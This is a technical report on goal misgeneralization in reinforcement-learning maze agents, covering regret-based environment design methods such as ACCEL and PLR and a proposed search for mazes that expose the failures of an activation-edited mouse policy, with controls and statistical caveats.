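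The definition only requires that some policy pursuing the proxy does badly. Suppose the cheese blocks the only way to the corner. The episode ends when the mouse takes the cheese, so no policy can reach the corner. All policies then tie under P, including those that avoid the cheese, so the layout is distinguishing. But a mouse that heads for the corner would run into the cheese and appear to have learned the right goal. A tester who finds a distinguishing layout still has to check what the agent does in it.

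### Why a good average can hide a wrong goal

Suppose a share α of the training layouts are distinguishing, and that this share rises to β in later use. Let Λ be a probability distribution over layouts. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it finds one whose average return is within ε of the maximum.

The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumes that returns run from 0 to 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal under P in later use and satisfies both

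Vᴿ(π; Λ_train) ≥ max Vᴿ(π′; Λ_train) − ε

Vᴿ(π; Λ_use) < max Vᴿ(π′; Λ_use) − β*C*.

The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy on every layout. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing layouts, but on distinguishing ones it does so in a way that loses more than *C*. It can lose at most 1 on each distinguishing layout, so its average loss in training is at most α, within the tolerance. For example, if 1 per cent of training mazes have cheese away from the corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If every maze it meets after training is distinguishing with a margin of 0.9, it loses more than 0.9.

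The theorem proves only that such a policy is possible. It does not predict which of the many near-optimal policies training will find.

The second theorem replaces the average with the worst case. Suppose training finds a policy π whose highest expected regret, over all possible distributions of layouts, is within ε of the lowest that any policy can achieve:

max_Λ Gᴿ(π; Λ) ≤ min_π′ max_Λ Gᴿ(π′; Λ) + ε.

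The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal in every maze, and the minimum on the right is zero. The expected regret of π is therefore at most ε, meaning its expected return is within ε of the best, on every distribution of layouts, however common the layouts that separate the goal from its proxy become. A corner-seeking mouse could not meet this condition, because an adversary would choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the mouse's regret would be high.

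The proof is short because the theorem assumes the hard part, which is that the adversary can find the worst distribution. If the adversary only gets within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens to ε + η. It weakens further if the agent sees only part of the maze, because there may then be no policy that is optimal on every layout. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in training. Once the agent's regret is down to the guaranteed bound on all layouts, the adversary offers only layouts where regret can't fall any further.

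Part of the argument also applies to a frozen agent, unlike the equilibrium theorems for PAIRED. If pursuing the wrong goal gives an agent regret above *C* on at least one layout, a perfect search for regret will return a layout where its regret is at least that high. But the search may return a different layout, where the regret comes from the agent getting lost.

### Three environments and five training methods

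Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments on 13-by-13 grids, adapting earlier ones by Langosco and colleagues. Each square has a 25 per cent chance of being a wall, so the layouts, unlike Procgen's mazes, can have loops, and some have no solution.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing layouts | Distinguishing layouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
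| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Keys and Chests, each chest uses up a key, and only chests earn a reward. An agent that grabs every key it can does well when keys are scarce, but wastes time when there are ten keys and three chests. The classification is only approximate here, because a key may lie on the best route anyway.

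The researchers mixed the two kinds of layout in proportions 1 − α and α, varying α from 0.00001 to 0.1, and also ran α = 0 and α = 1 for comparison. They compared five training methods: random layouts, plus robust PLR and ACCEL, each with the same two ways of estimating regret.

The sampled estimate is the highest return that the agent has ever achieved on the layout during training, minus its current average. The exact estimate uses the best return possible. For the two cheese games, a program finds the shortest distance *d* to the cheese, which makes the best return γ^(*d*−1). With γ at 0.999, cheese 30 steps away is still worth 0.97. For Keys and Chests, a program compares 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests. (The exact estimate still samples the agent's own average return.)

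ACCEL made 12 small mutations each time it changed a stored layout. In the main experiments, these could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting position, and in Keys and Chests they could also move a key or a chest. They could not move the cheese or the dish, or change the number of keys and chests, so they never turned a non-distinguishing layout into a distinguishing one.

### What the search found

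Random training produced agents with the wrong goal until distinguishing layouts made up about 10 per cent of the total in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1 per cent in Cheese on a Dish. (Langosco and colleagues had found 2 per cent to be enough in a platform game called CoinRun.)

The search methods mostly needed far fewer distinguishing layouts. In Cheese in the Corner, all four learned the intended goal when 1 per cent of layouts were distinguishing, and some did so at lower rates. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every positive α, down to one distinguishing layout in 100,000.

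Low scores on distinguishing layouts could also come from poor navigation, so the researchers also tested the agents on non-distinguishing layouts. The agents did well there, except for some Keys and Chests agents that had never trained on such layouts. Agents that scored badly on distinguishing layouts scored well there under the proxy goal. The mice could still navigate, but they went to the corner or the dish.

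The search methods did better because they trained more often on layouts that separate the goal from its proxy than the generator produced them. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, and a regret close to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere, a short walk away. The search therefore keeps mazes where the cheese is close by but not in the corner.

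Based on the published settings, ACCEL drew roughly 1.6 million fresh layouts in a run of 200 million training steps. At a rate of one in 100,000, only about 16 of these would have been distinguishing. ACCEL could store them and make mutated copies, which were also distinguishing. The mutations never moved the cheese, so the copies had at most about 16 different cheese positions, but the mouse also learned to find cheese elsewhere. Robust PLR drew about twice as many fresh layouts but could only replay the distinguishing ones it found, not mutate them.

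Searching for layouts with low return failed, as it had for Dennis and colleagues. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed robust PLR and ACCEL to score mazes by low return, about 80 per cent of the stored mazes in Cheese in the Corner had no route to the cheese for most values of α. The generator produces such mazes 18 per cent of the time when the cheese is in the corner and 7 per cent when it is placed at random. Agents trained this way did badly even in ordinary mazes.

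The search methods took about twice as long to run as random training, because they also had to play layouts without training on them, so the thresholds for random training might only reflect too little training time. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers extended random training to 1.5 billion steps. It gradually overcame the wrong goal when one layout in 1,000 was distinguishing, but at lower rates it still did worse than most search methods did after 200 million steps.

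The thresholds also depend on how the agent's input is encoded. In the main Cheese on a Dish experiments, the network's input showed the dish's position in six channels and the cheese's in one, which made the dish easier to learn. With a single channel for the dish, even random training was fairly robust at small values of α. The 1 per cent figure is therefore not a general estimate of what share of distinguishing layouts an agent needs.

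### When the regret estimate misleads the search

ACCEL with the sampled estimate did worse than random training in Keys and Chests. The sampled estimate was also the only one that didn't raise the share of distinguishing layouts there.

The cause is probably that the sampled estimate uses the agent's best return so far in place of the true maximum. With ten chests, an agent holding a key easily bumps into a chest, so its best return is close to that maximum. With three chests, it rarely gets a high return by luck, so the estimate understates its regret in the layouts that would expose its preference for keys. ACCEL made this worse by copying layouts that the estimate wrongly ranked highly.

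A sampled estimate can thus miss a failure of skill, and it can also steer a search away from a wrong goal. The newer estimate in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* helped agents learn to use keys and doors, but those experiments had no proxy goal, so they do not show whether it would fix this problem.

### What the mutations can reach

In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the mutations that ACCEL could make. The table describes the four versions in Cheese in the Corner.

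| Version | What happens to the cheese in a mutated copy |
| --- | --- |
| Identity (used in the main experiments) | It stays where it was |
| Constant | It moves to a random square with probability α and otherwise to the corner |
| Binomial | Each of the 12 mutations has a 1-in-12 chance of being a move like the one in the constant version |
| Unrestricted | It always moves to a random square |

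The constant version did worse than the identity version. If one training layout in 1,000 has its cheese away from the corner, the constant version puts the cheese back in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 copies, so a rare useful layout almost never produces useful copies. The binomial version, which leaves the cheese where it was in about 35 per cent of copies, performed between the other two.

Even at α = 0, when the generator never produced distinguishing layouts, the unrestricted version found them with either regret estimate and filled its store with them. It could also prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal. At α = 0, the identity version had no distinguishing layout to copy and no way to make one.

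The researchers designed the more limited versions to imitate training that rarely or never includes the informative cases. A tester has no reason to accept these limits and can allow any mutation that produces a valid maze, but still has to decide what counts as a mutation. If an agent's wrong goal only shows when two objects are apart, a search that only moves walls will never reveal it, even with accurate regret scores.

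### Success by cheese position

For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers also mapped where the cheese had to be for each agent to find it. They made 122 copies of one maze, keeping the walls and the mouse's start the same but putting the cheese on a different open square in each. They ran one agent from each combination of training method and α for 512 steps per copy, enough for at least four attempts, and coloured each square by the agent's average return when the cheese was there.

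The area where agents found the cheese grew as α rose and as the search method became more powerful. Some agents also had blind spots, which were cheese positions where they failed. An average over random mazes would include these failures without showing where they were. The maps cover only one maze and one training run per combination, with a few attempts per square, so any individual blind spot could be due to chance and would need a retest.

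A map like this doesn't require a search, because one object in one maze has few possible positions. But there are far too many wall layouts to try them all, since each of the 169 squares can be open or blocked.

### From training agents to testing them

A tester could copy several parts of this experiment directly. Exact regret is just as easy to compute for an edited agent's target square, so the tester could avoid the problem with sampled estimates in Keys and Chests. The tester could also score the same run under two goals, which takes little extra work, to check whether an agent that missed one destination was heading competently for the other.

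It is less certain how well the search itself would work, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues mainly measured how agents behaved after training against it, not how quickly it exposed a finished agent. A frozen agent should be easier to expose in one respect, because it keeps failing in the same mazes. Once an agent in training starts to seek the cheese, it no longer has high regret in the mazes that exposed it.

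The agents also had no internal edits. They learned their wrong goals from training layouts that the researchers had designed for that purpose, so the researchers knew which proxy to score. An edit may cause failures that don't match any goal anyone has thought of.

The biggest gap is that the important layouts differed in where the objects were. The researchers classified a maze in Cheese in the Corner only by whether the cheese was in the corner. Walls mattered only because they could make the cheese unreachable or lengthen the walk. The straight maze and the detour maze, by contrast, differ only in their walls. The experiment is good evidence that a regret search can find and multiply informative placements of objects, but it barely tests whether one can find informative arrangements of walls.

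### Later work on the same kind of maze

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues reused Cheese in the Corner without its inner walls. They trained agents with α between 0.4 and 0.7, so the cheese was often away from the corner. Many agents still learned to seek the corner before they learned to seek the cheese. These agents first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on a shortest route, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. At some settings with little discounting, agents skipped the corner-seeking stage.

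An agent in the middle stage would look partly competent in a random test. It never moves right or down, so it finds the cheese only when the cheese is above it, to its left, or both. That is true of 29 per cent of the 14,520 possible pairs of positions on the 11-by-11 open grid, and in all of those cases the agent takes a shortest route. With so few possible pairs, Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly and did not need to search.

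They interpret the stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity, in which training settles first on simple policies with high regret and later on complex ones with low regret. Their complexity estimate averaged 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages, over 25 runs at one setting. If this is right, an agent can have a simple wrong goal just because its training ended early, even if it trained on many layouts that separate the right goal from its proxy.

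Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also used object positions to reveal goals. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in random 8-by-8 mazes, then trained 96 of them on a second object. They tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

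A single score per object, fitted separately for each agent, correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 90 per cent of held-out pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although training had never required them to choose between objects in this way. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Preferences for features of the first object persisted after training on the second, even when the two objects had nothing in common, so learning a new goal did not reliably remove the old one.

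## Aiming the search at an edited agent

The procedure below combines published methods to search for mazes that defeat an edited agent. Nobody appears to have published a run of the whole search on such an agent. The search takes its score from PAIRED, its mutations from ACCEL, and its use of a frozen agent from MADRID, the football search by Samvelyan and colleagues. The agent is the mouse that Mini and colleagues retargeted, with an edit that should send it to a target square T.

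1. Freeze the edited mouse. Pay it 1 for reaching T and nothing for anything else, with the usual discount for delay.
2. For each candidate maze, find the best possible return with a shortest-path program, and discard the maze if no route leads to T.
3. Measure the edited mouse's average return. Then measure the average return of a reference agent, which is the same network without the edit, in the same maze with real cheese on T. The score is the reference agent's return minus the edited mouse's return, or the "gap" for short.
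4. Store the mazes with the largest gaps. Pick a stored maze, change a few walls, score the result, and store it if its gap is large. Repeat.

The tester also has to decide whether to put real cheese elsewhere in the edited mouse's maze. Leaving it out, as Mini and colleagues did, makes the test easier. If the cheese stays in, the shortest-path program has to treat its square as a wall, because the episode ends when the mouse takes the cheese.

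### The same network as reference agent

When Dennis and colleagues define regret for PAIRED, they first imagine a protagonist that no longer changes. A second agent, the antagonist, trains in one maze until it does as well as possible there, and the protagonist's regret is the difference in return:

regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist).

Training an antagonist to perfection in every maze would take far too long, so PAIRED trains both agents alongside the generator. The search proposed here uses the same formula, with the edited mouse as protagonist and the reference agent as antagonist. Neither agent learns during the search.

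The comparison may look unfair, because the reference agent gets a picture with cheese on T and the edited mouse does not. But drawing the cheese can count as part of the reference agent's policy: take the maze, draw cheese on T, and do what the unedited network does. It is then one of the policies that the definition of regret already covers, and its return cannot be higher than the best possible return. The edited mouse's regret splits into two parts:

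regret = (best return − reference return) + (reference return − edited return).

The first part of the regret is how far the network falls short even when it has real cheese to find. The second part is the gap, which therefore can't exceed the regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a similar quantity for agents that see only part of a maze. Their restricted regret compares an agent with the best policy in a chosen set rather than the best policy overall. If the set contains only the edited mouse and the reference agent, the mouse's restricted regret equals the gap, or zero where the gap is negative.

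Suppose T is 14 steps from the start in each of two mazes, the edited mouse reaches T in 20 per cent of its runs in each maze, and every successful run by either agent takes the shortest route. With γ at 0.99, the best return is 0.99¹⁴, or 0.869. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues start discounting one step later, which would make it 0.878.)

| | First maze | Second maze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference agent's success rate | 90% | 25% |
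| Reference agent's return | 0.782 | 0.217 |
| Edited mouse's return | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| Edited mouse's regret | 0.695 | 0.695 |
| Gap | 0.608 | 0.043 |

A search for high regret would rank the two mazes equally, but the gap is about 0.61 in the first and 0.04 in the second. In the second maze, the network seldom reaches T even for real cheese, so the edit could have had little effect. A search that ignored the gap would probably return mostly mazes like the second, because mazes that defeat one agent tend to defeat others.

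To reduce noise, PAIRED uses the antagonist's best return over several attempts, but the tester should use average returns for both agents. In ten attempts at the second maze, the reference agent would have a 94 per cent chance of reaching T at least once. If it did, its best return would be 0.869, and the gap would be 0.695 instead of 0.043.

Comparing against the reference agent also hides some failures that matter. The unedited mouse often ignores real cheese and goes to the top-right corner. If the mouse goes to the corner both when edited and when offered real cheese, the gap is close to zero, even though the old goal still has a strong influence. A tester should therefore keep a second list of mazes with high regret and a small gap. A maze on this list is not especially hard to navigate if one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues trained with larger cheese regions reaches real cheese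 on T.

Dennis and colleagues tried something similar during training, letting the best performer in a group of agents act as the antagonist. Agents trained this way did worse than those trained with ordinary PAIRED, perhaps because the generator and a changing antagonist could not coordinate. That problem does not arise when every agent is frozen, so a tester can add reference agents freely, as MADRID did with its 51 policies.

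### Scoring a maze without luck

MADRID measured each layout with four repeats, which is too few here. Suppose both mice reach T half the time, so the true gap is zero. In four runs each, the reference agent will succeed at least three more times than the edited mouse in 3.5 per cent of such mazes. With T 14 steps away, the measured gap would then be 0.65 or more. A search through 10,000 of these mazes would store about 350 of them despite there being no true gap. With 20 runs each, a false gap of that size would appear in fewer than one in a million such mazes.

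For this mouse, the tester can avoid sampling altogether. The network has no memory, so its choice depends only on the current picture. Mini and colleagues already work out its action probabilities at every open square, by placing the mouse there and running the network once. Let *V*(*s*) be the expected return from square *s*. Then *V*(T) = 1, and for every other square

*V*(*s*) = γ Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) · *V*(*sₐ*),

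where *sₐ* is the square that action *a* leads to. If a wall is in the way, or the action is to do nothing, *sₐ* is *s* itself. (If there is real cheese elsewhere, *V* is zero on its square.) This gives one linear equation per square, and a computer solves them all together in a moment. The value at the starting square is the mouse's exact expected return, apart from the small effect of the time limit.

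The largest Procgen mazes, 25 by 25, have 337 open squares. Scoring one exactly takes 337 network evaluations each for the edited mouse and the reference agent, or 674 in all. Sampling 20 runs of each on a 14-step route would take at least 560, and many more if some runs failed. The exact method therefore takes about as much computation as sampling and has no noise. It would not work for the agents that Dennis and colleagues trained, which see only part of the maze and remember what they have seen. A tester would have to sample runs of these agents, then rerun the stored mazes to remove those that scored well by chance.

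### Scores made for training

ACCEL's own score, positive value loss, would be a bad choice here because it depends on the returns that the network's value function predicts. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) warns that the score is biased because these predictions are tied to the agent's current policy, which may be poor. An edited mouse has a worse problem, because its value function learned to predict rewards for cheese in the top-right region, while the tester rewards reaching T.

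To see the effect, suppose the value function predicts 0.3 at every square of every maze. Suppose also that there is no discounting, λ is 1, and a run that times out counts as finished. The table gives four scores for four mazes.

| Edited mouse reaches T | Reference agent reaches T | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo | Learnability | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | Always | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
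| 20% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Never | 90% | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Never | Never | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Positive value loss is highest for the maze that the edited mouse handles perfectly, because the value function predicts a low return and each success exceeds that prediction. The tester most wants to find the maze where only the edit fails, but on all three training scores it ties with a maze where T is walled off.

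The negative numbers arise because maximum Monte Carlo, in the form that *MAESTRO* (2023) also uses, subtracts the predictions from a best return of zero. The sampled estimate of Abdel Sadek and colleagues does not use the predictions, so it is zero in this case. A tester could correct the predictions by training a new value function for T, or by using the exact *V*(*s*) above, but a search using these scores would still miss the mazes where the edit always fails.

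Yuan and colleagues criticise PAIRED because layouts with high regret tend to be too hard for the agent to learn from at its current stage. This is a fair criticism of a training method, but it hardly matters when testing a frozen agent, which won't learn from any layout.

### Seeds, wall swaps and arbitrary walls

The simplest set of mazes to search is the one that the usual generator produces. The program tries one seed after another and keeps the mazes with the largest gaps. For the mouse, the seeds should come from outside the training range. Every failure is then a maze that the generator can produce, and the same runs also give an ordinary estimate of the failure rate. But nearby seeds give unrelated mazes, so finding a seed with a large gap doesn't help the program find another. The search can't use mutation to improve on it and amounts to random testing. If one maze in 1,000 defeats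 the edit, 10,000 seeds should give about ten examples. If the rate is one in a million, they will probably give none.

A second option is to search only loop-free mazes, moving from one to another by swapping walls. In Procgen's mazes, the squares with two even coordinates, called rooms here, are always open. Opening another square between neighbouring rooms creates exactly one loop, because there was already one route between those rooms. Closing any other square between rooms on that loop removes it and keeps every room reachable.

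```
straight maze      one wall opened    another closed

.  .  .  #  .      .  .  .  .  .      .  .  .  .  .
.  #  .  #  .      .  #  .  #  .      .  #  .  #  .
.  #  C  #  .      .  #  C  #  .      .  #  C  #  .
.  #  #  #  .      .  #  #  #  .      .  #  #  #  .
S  .  .  .  T      S  .  .  .  T      S  .  .  #  T
```

In the middle picture, the loop runs around the edge of the grid. Seven in-between squares on it were open before the change, and closing any one of them gives a valid maze. Five of these choices leave the mouse a four-step walk to T. The other two block the bottom row and force the mouse into the twelve-step detour.

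A swap also avoids the trap described earlier, in which neither half of the change from the straight maze to the detour maze raises the regret, because it makes both halves before the program scores the result. Of the 22 possible swaps from the straight maze, five lengthen the route to T from four steps to twelve. A program that opens a random wall and then closes a random square on the loop makes one of these five about 19 per cent of the time. Any of them would defeat a mouse that is merely pulled towards T. In three of the five, however, the new route runs through the cheese. With real cheese on that square, T is out of reach, and the shortest-path check would discard the maze.

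Swaps can turn any loop-free maze into any other of the same size. This takes at most four swaps on the small grid and at most 144 on the largest Procgen grid. The start and T should both be rooms, because a swap could otherwise put a wall on one of them. The swapped mazes have the same structure as the mazes the mouse trained on, but the search picks them with different frequencies than the generator would, so the mouse's failure rate on them is not its failure rate on generated mazes.

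The third option, which ACCEL uses, is to add or remove walls anywhere. The small grid has only 192 loop-free mazes, but there are about 8.4 million ways to place walls on the 23 squares other than S and T. These layouts include open rooms, loops and isolated blocks, so they allow tests that loop-free mazes cannot, such as whether the edited mouse takes the shorter of two routes. Many of them have no route to T, and nearly all the rest are unfamiliar to this mouse. The reference agent gives some protection, since a maze that confuses the network in general will usually also confuse it when the cheese is real. But the edit itself may work worse in unfamiliar pictures, even if it works well in every maze of the normal kind. For the agents of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which trained on randomly scattered walls, adding or removing walls anywhere would be the natural choice.

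For the mouse, random seeds are a sensible place to start because they take little compute and give a baseline failure rate. If failures on them are rare, wall swaps come next. Arbitrary walls are best kept for specific questions about loops and open spaces.

### Mutation or a learned generator

ACCEL mutates layouts that the agent has learned to solve. A frozen mouse never learns, so a mutation search on it should mutate mazes with large gaps instead. The search also needs a way to keep the store from filling with variants of one maze.

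MADRID did this with MAP-Elites, a standard technique, keeping only the highest-regret layouts in each cell of the pitch. A tester could divide mazes into cells by the length of the detour (the walking distance to T minus the straight-line distance) or by how far T is from the route to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues found that their edits work less well on targets far from that route, so a search without cells would probably return mostly mazes with such targets.

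Another option is to compare the agent's behavior. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes DIPLR, a version of robust PLR that ranks stored layouts by both regret and variety. It measures variety by the Wasserstein distance between the agent's paths, which is roughly how far the points of one path would have to move to match another. This could detect when two different-looking mazes lead the mouse along the same path to the same wrong place.

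The alternative to mutation is a learned generator like PAIRED's, trained with the gap as its reward. Freezing both mice removes one of the difficulties that Mediratta and colleagues identified, because the reward for a given maze no longer changes while the generator is learning. Two difficulties remain. The generator still makes up to 52 choices before it gets any reward. And once it finds a maze with a large gap, it can keep getting the same reward by repeating that maze, because a frozen mouse never learns to solve it. The generator receives random numbers as part of its input, so it could vary its mazes, but doing so would not increase its reward.

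A bonus for varied choices would help. The store of past layouts in REPAIRED, a combination of PAIRED and robust PLR from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, might also help. It would preserve the layouts the generator found before converging on one, but would not by itself make the generator produce different ones.

The closest available comparison comes from training. Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced ACCEL's random mutations with a network that learned which changes produced a high positive value loss. The resulting agents succeeded in 74 per cent of attempts on the test mazes, against 79 per cent with random mutations. Both figures have a standard error of 4 points, so the difference may be due to chance, but the learned mutations clearly did not help much.

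Mutation also takes little compute. Scoring 50,000 mutated mazes of the largest size with the exact method would take about 34 million network evaluations. Parker-Holder and colleagues used 369 million steps to train one ACCEL agent on mazes, and a tester doesn't need to train an agent. Mutation is the better choice for a single edit, but a learned generator might be worth training for someone with hundreds of edits to test, if it could take the target as an input and reuse what it had learned about one edit on the next.

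### Controls

The first control is the unedited mouse with no cheese on T, because some targets are on the way to the top-right corner and the mouse will pass through them anyway. Suppose the edited mouse reaches T in 20 per cent of runs and the reference agent in 90 per cent, a gap of 70 points. If the unedited mouse never reaches T, the edit has added 20 points out of a possible 90. If the unedited mouse reaches T in 15 per cent of runs, the edit has added 5 points out of a possible 75, though the gap is still 70.

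A random edit of equal size tests whether the goal edit simply damages the network. It could change one activation in a randomly chosen channel, at the same position in the grid. Both edits should change the activation by the same amount, rather than set it to the same value, because setting an activation to +5.5 is a bigger change from −1 than from +3. Mini and colleagues used random channels as a control in their resampling experiment, but their comparison of retargeting methods does not include a random edit.

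The tester should put real cheese on T before checking whether the randomly edited mouse reaches it in an empty maze, because otherwise nothing sends the mouse there. If the random edit then lowers the success rate from 90 to 40 per cent, changes of this size disrupt navigation, and some of the real edit's failures may have the same cause. The tester can also combine the real edit with real cheese on T. If the mouse then walks straight to T, it can still find its way with the edit in place, so damage probably did not cause its earlier failure.

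The last control is a shallow edit that checks whether the search can find known failures. The tester could change the network's final output to favour any step that reduces the mouse's straight-line distance to T. This reproduces the mouse that is merely pulled, and mazes with long detours should defeat it. If the search does not find such mazes, it will not be useful for testing subtler edits.

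The crude version is too easy, because about half the mazes on the small grid defeat such a mouse. A harder version would start with the reference agent, which navigates well, and make it follow the straight-line rule only in mazes with an unusually long detour. If one random maze in 1,000 has such a detour, random testing needs about 3,000 mazes for a 95 per cent chance of finding one, and the search should need far fewer. The mouse should also follow the bad rule more often as the detour grows, because a search can't work towards a failure that has no earlier signs. Nobody knows whether the failures of real edits set in gradually, so a sensible test would include one planted weakness that does and one that does not.

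The same search can also compare edits. Besides the single change to channel 55 and the +1.0 change to all 11 channels, Mini and colleagues tried setting one activation to +2.3 in each of the seven channels that seemed most effective. They found that editing several channels worked better than editing one, even when the change to the single channel was much stronger. Testing each edit on the mazes that defeat the others would show whether editing more channels eliminates the failures of the single-channel edit or only makes them rarer.

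### What to record about each failure

A large gap means that the edited mouse seldom reached T in time. The tester also needs to know what the mouse did instead. The three main outcomes are that it went to its old target, got stuck, or wandered, and each suggests a different explanation.

Going to the old target may well be the most common failure. When Mini and colleagues copied in the cheese channels from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. But the top-right corner is a poor definition of the old target, because in one of their mazes the unedited mouse settled towards the bottom right and never reached the top. A safer definition is where the unedited mouse ends up in the same maze without cheese. If the edited mouse's maze contains real cheese, reaching it should count as a separate result, because the cheese is a second old target.

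A mouse is stuck if it spends, say, its last 50 steps on the same one or two squares. The tester should also record where it got stuck, because the location can suggest why. Stopping against a wall two squares from T, as in the detour maze, suggests a mere pull toward T, while getting stuck at a junction suggests that two attractions are about equally strong. A mouse that keeps moving but settles nowhere has wandered. Because the mouse acts partly at random, the tester should record how often each outcome occurs in a maze instead of giving the maze a single label.

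The grid of channel 55 is too coarse for the edit to specify T exactly, so the search may produce mazes where T is at the end of a long corridor and an easier corridor runs beside it. The edited mouse may then walk to the square next to T on the wrong side of the wall. The reference agent receives the full picture, including the cheese, and goes to the right place, so the gap is large. These near misses show a real imprecision in the edit, but such mazes could crowd out the more interesting ones. Recording the straight-line distance between T and the mouse's final square makes them easy to set aside.

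Finally, the tester should save each maze's ancestors and the total number of mazes scored. Ten failing mazes that descend from one maze by a few wall swaps probably show the same failure, and a search that finds no failures in 500 mazes has tested the edit much less than one that finds none in 50,000.

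## How searched layouts and random mazes differ as evidence

Testing the edited mouse on random mazes measures how often it fails, while a search finds specific layouts where it fails. Which evidence matters more depends on the claim about the edit. A few failures found by search cannot refute the claim that the mouse reaches the target square T in 99 per cent of ordinary mazes. But a single sound counterexample refutes the claim that the mouse now seeks T wherever it would have sought cheese, and no number of successes in random mazes can prove that claim.

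### A rate for one generator

If an edited mouse fails in none of 300 random mazes, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. This conclusion requires no theory of how the edit works. It also covers failures that nobody has thought of, as long as they are common enough to appear in the sample.

The failure rate on random mazes holds only for the generator that drew them. On the small grid from the start of the report, a mouse that is merely pulled towards T needs the whole bottom row to be open. If a generator draws every loop-free maze equally often, the row is open 49 per cent of the time. Another common generator, randomised depth-first search, digs a winding corridor and backs up only when it gets stuck. If it starts at S, it opens the whole bottom row only when it turns right at S and then carries straight on, which happens 25 per cent of the time.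 The same mouse therefore fails in 51 per cent of mazes from the first generator and 75 per cent from the second.

### What one failing maze proves

A maze where the mouse reliably fails proves that such mazes exist, but a tester can't use importance sampling to estimate a failure rate from it without knowing how likely the search was to pick it. ACCEL doesn't provide that probability, because whether it produces a particular maze depends on which earlier mazes it stored and how it randomly changed them. PAIRED comes closer, because its generator is a network that assigns a probability to each placement. But the same maze of 50 wall blocks can be built in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders, and its probability is the sum over all of them. Even if someone could estimate that sum, a generator that has converged on a few designs would leave most kinds of maze practically untested.

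A tester can estimate the failure rate indirectly. Suppose every failing maze found by a search has a detour of more than 20 steps. A program can draw a million ordinary mazes and count how many have such a detour, without running the mouse. The tester then runs the mouse in a random sample of those that do. If one maze in 1,000 has the long detour and the mouse fails in 80 per cent of the sample, this kind of failure occurs in about 0.08 per cent of ordinary mazes. The overall failure rate must be at least that high, and could be higher because the mouse may also fail for other reasons.

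### When a search finds nothing

When a search finds no failure, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the search finds weaknesses that testers have planted. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an edit has a certain weakness. If the search finds that weakness 90 per cent of the time when someone plants it, finding nothing lowers the probability to 9 per cent. If the search finds it only 20 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to 44 per cent. Real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones, so even the 9 per cent is probably too low.

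*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) contains a real example of a misleading search. The researchers started with KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. For nine rounds, they trained the program to resist an adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the improved program. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did rather badly, so someone who stopped at one of those rounds might have wrongly concluded that the program had become robust. The adversary from round nine, which trained for longer, beat the programs from every round. Tseng and colleagues think the three weaker adversaries had got stuck during training.

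### Bad luck that looks like failure

If a mouse reaches T 80 per cent of the time in some maze, the probability that it gets there three times or fewer in ten runs is 0.00086. A search through 10,000 such mazes would therefore produce about nine false failures.

Suppose that ten of the 10,000 mazes have a true success rate of 10 per cent. Nearly all of these will also show three successes or fewer. The tester will list about 19 failures, nearly half of them due to luck.

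A retest like the one Rutherford and colleagues used removes nearly all the false failures. If each maze on the list gets ten fresh runs and the threshold stays the same, the chance that any of the nine false failures stays on the list is below 1 per cent, and a truly bad maze stays on it 99 per cent of the time.

A search that mutates its stored mazes should retest them as it goes, or it will waste effort on variants of mazes that were never hard for the agent.

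### Choosing mazes before seeing the agent fail

A tester can also pick mazes without looking at the edited mouse's results. The tester writes down two or more explanations of what the edit did, works out the path each predicts in many candidate mazes, and keeps the mazes where the predictions differ. Here, the two explanations are that T has replaced the old goal and that the edit only pulls the mouse in T's direction. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' distinguishing layouts separate a true goal from its proxy in a similar way.

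The detour maze separates these two explanations, but it has a weakness. Its route to T runs through the top-right corner, so a mouse that has kept its old habit of going there would take the first eight of the twelve steps correctly. In this maze, with T in the top-left corner, all three explanations predict different endings:

```
fork maze

T  .  .  #  .
#  #  .  #  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  #  .  #  #
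S  #  .  .  .
```

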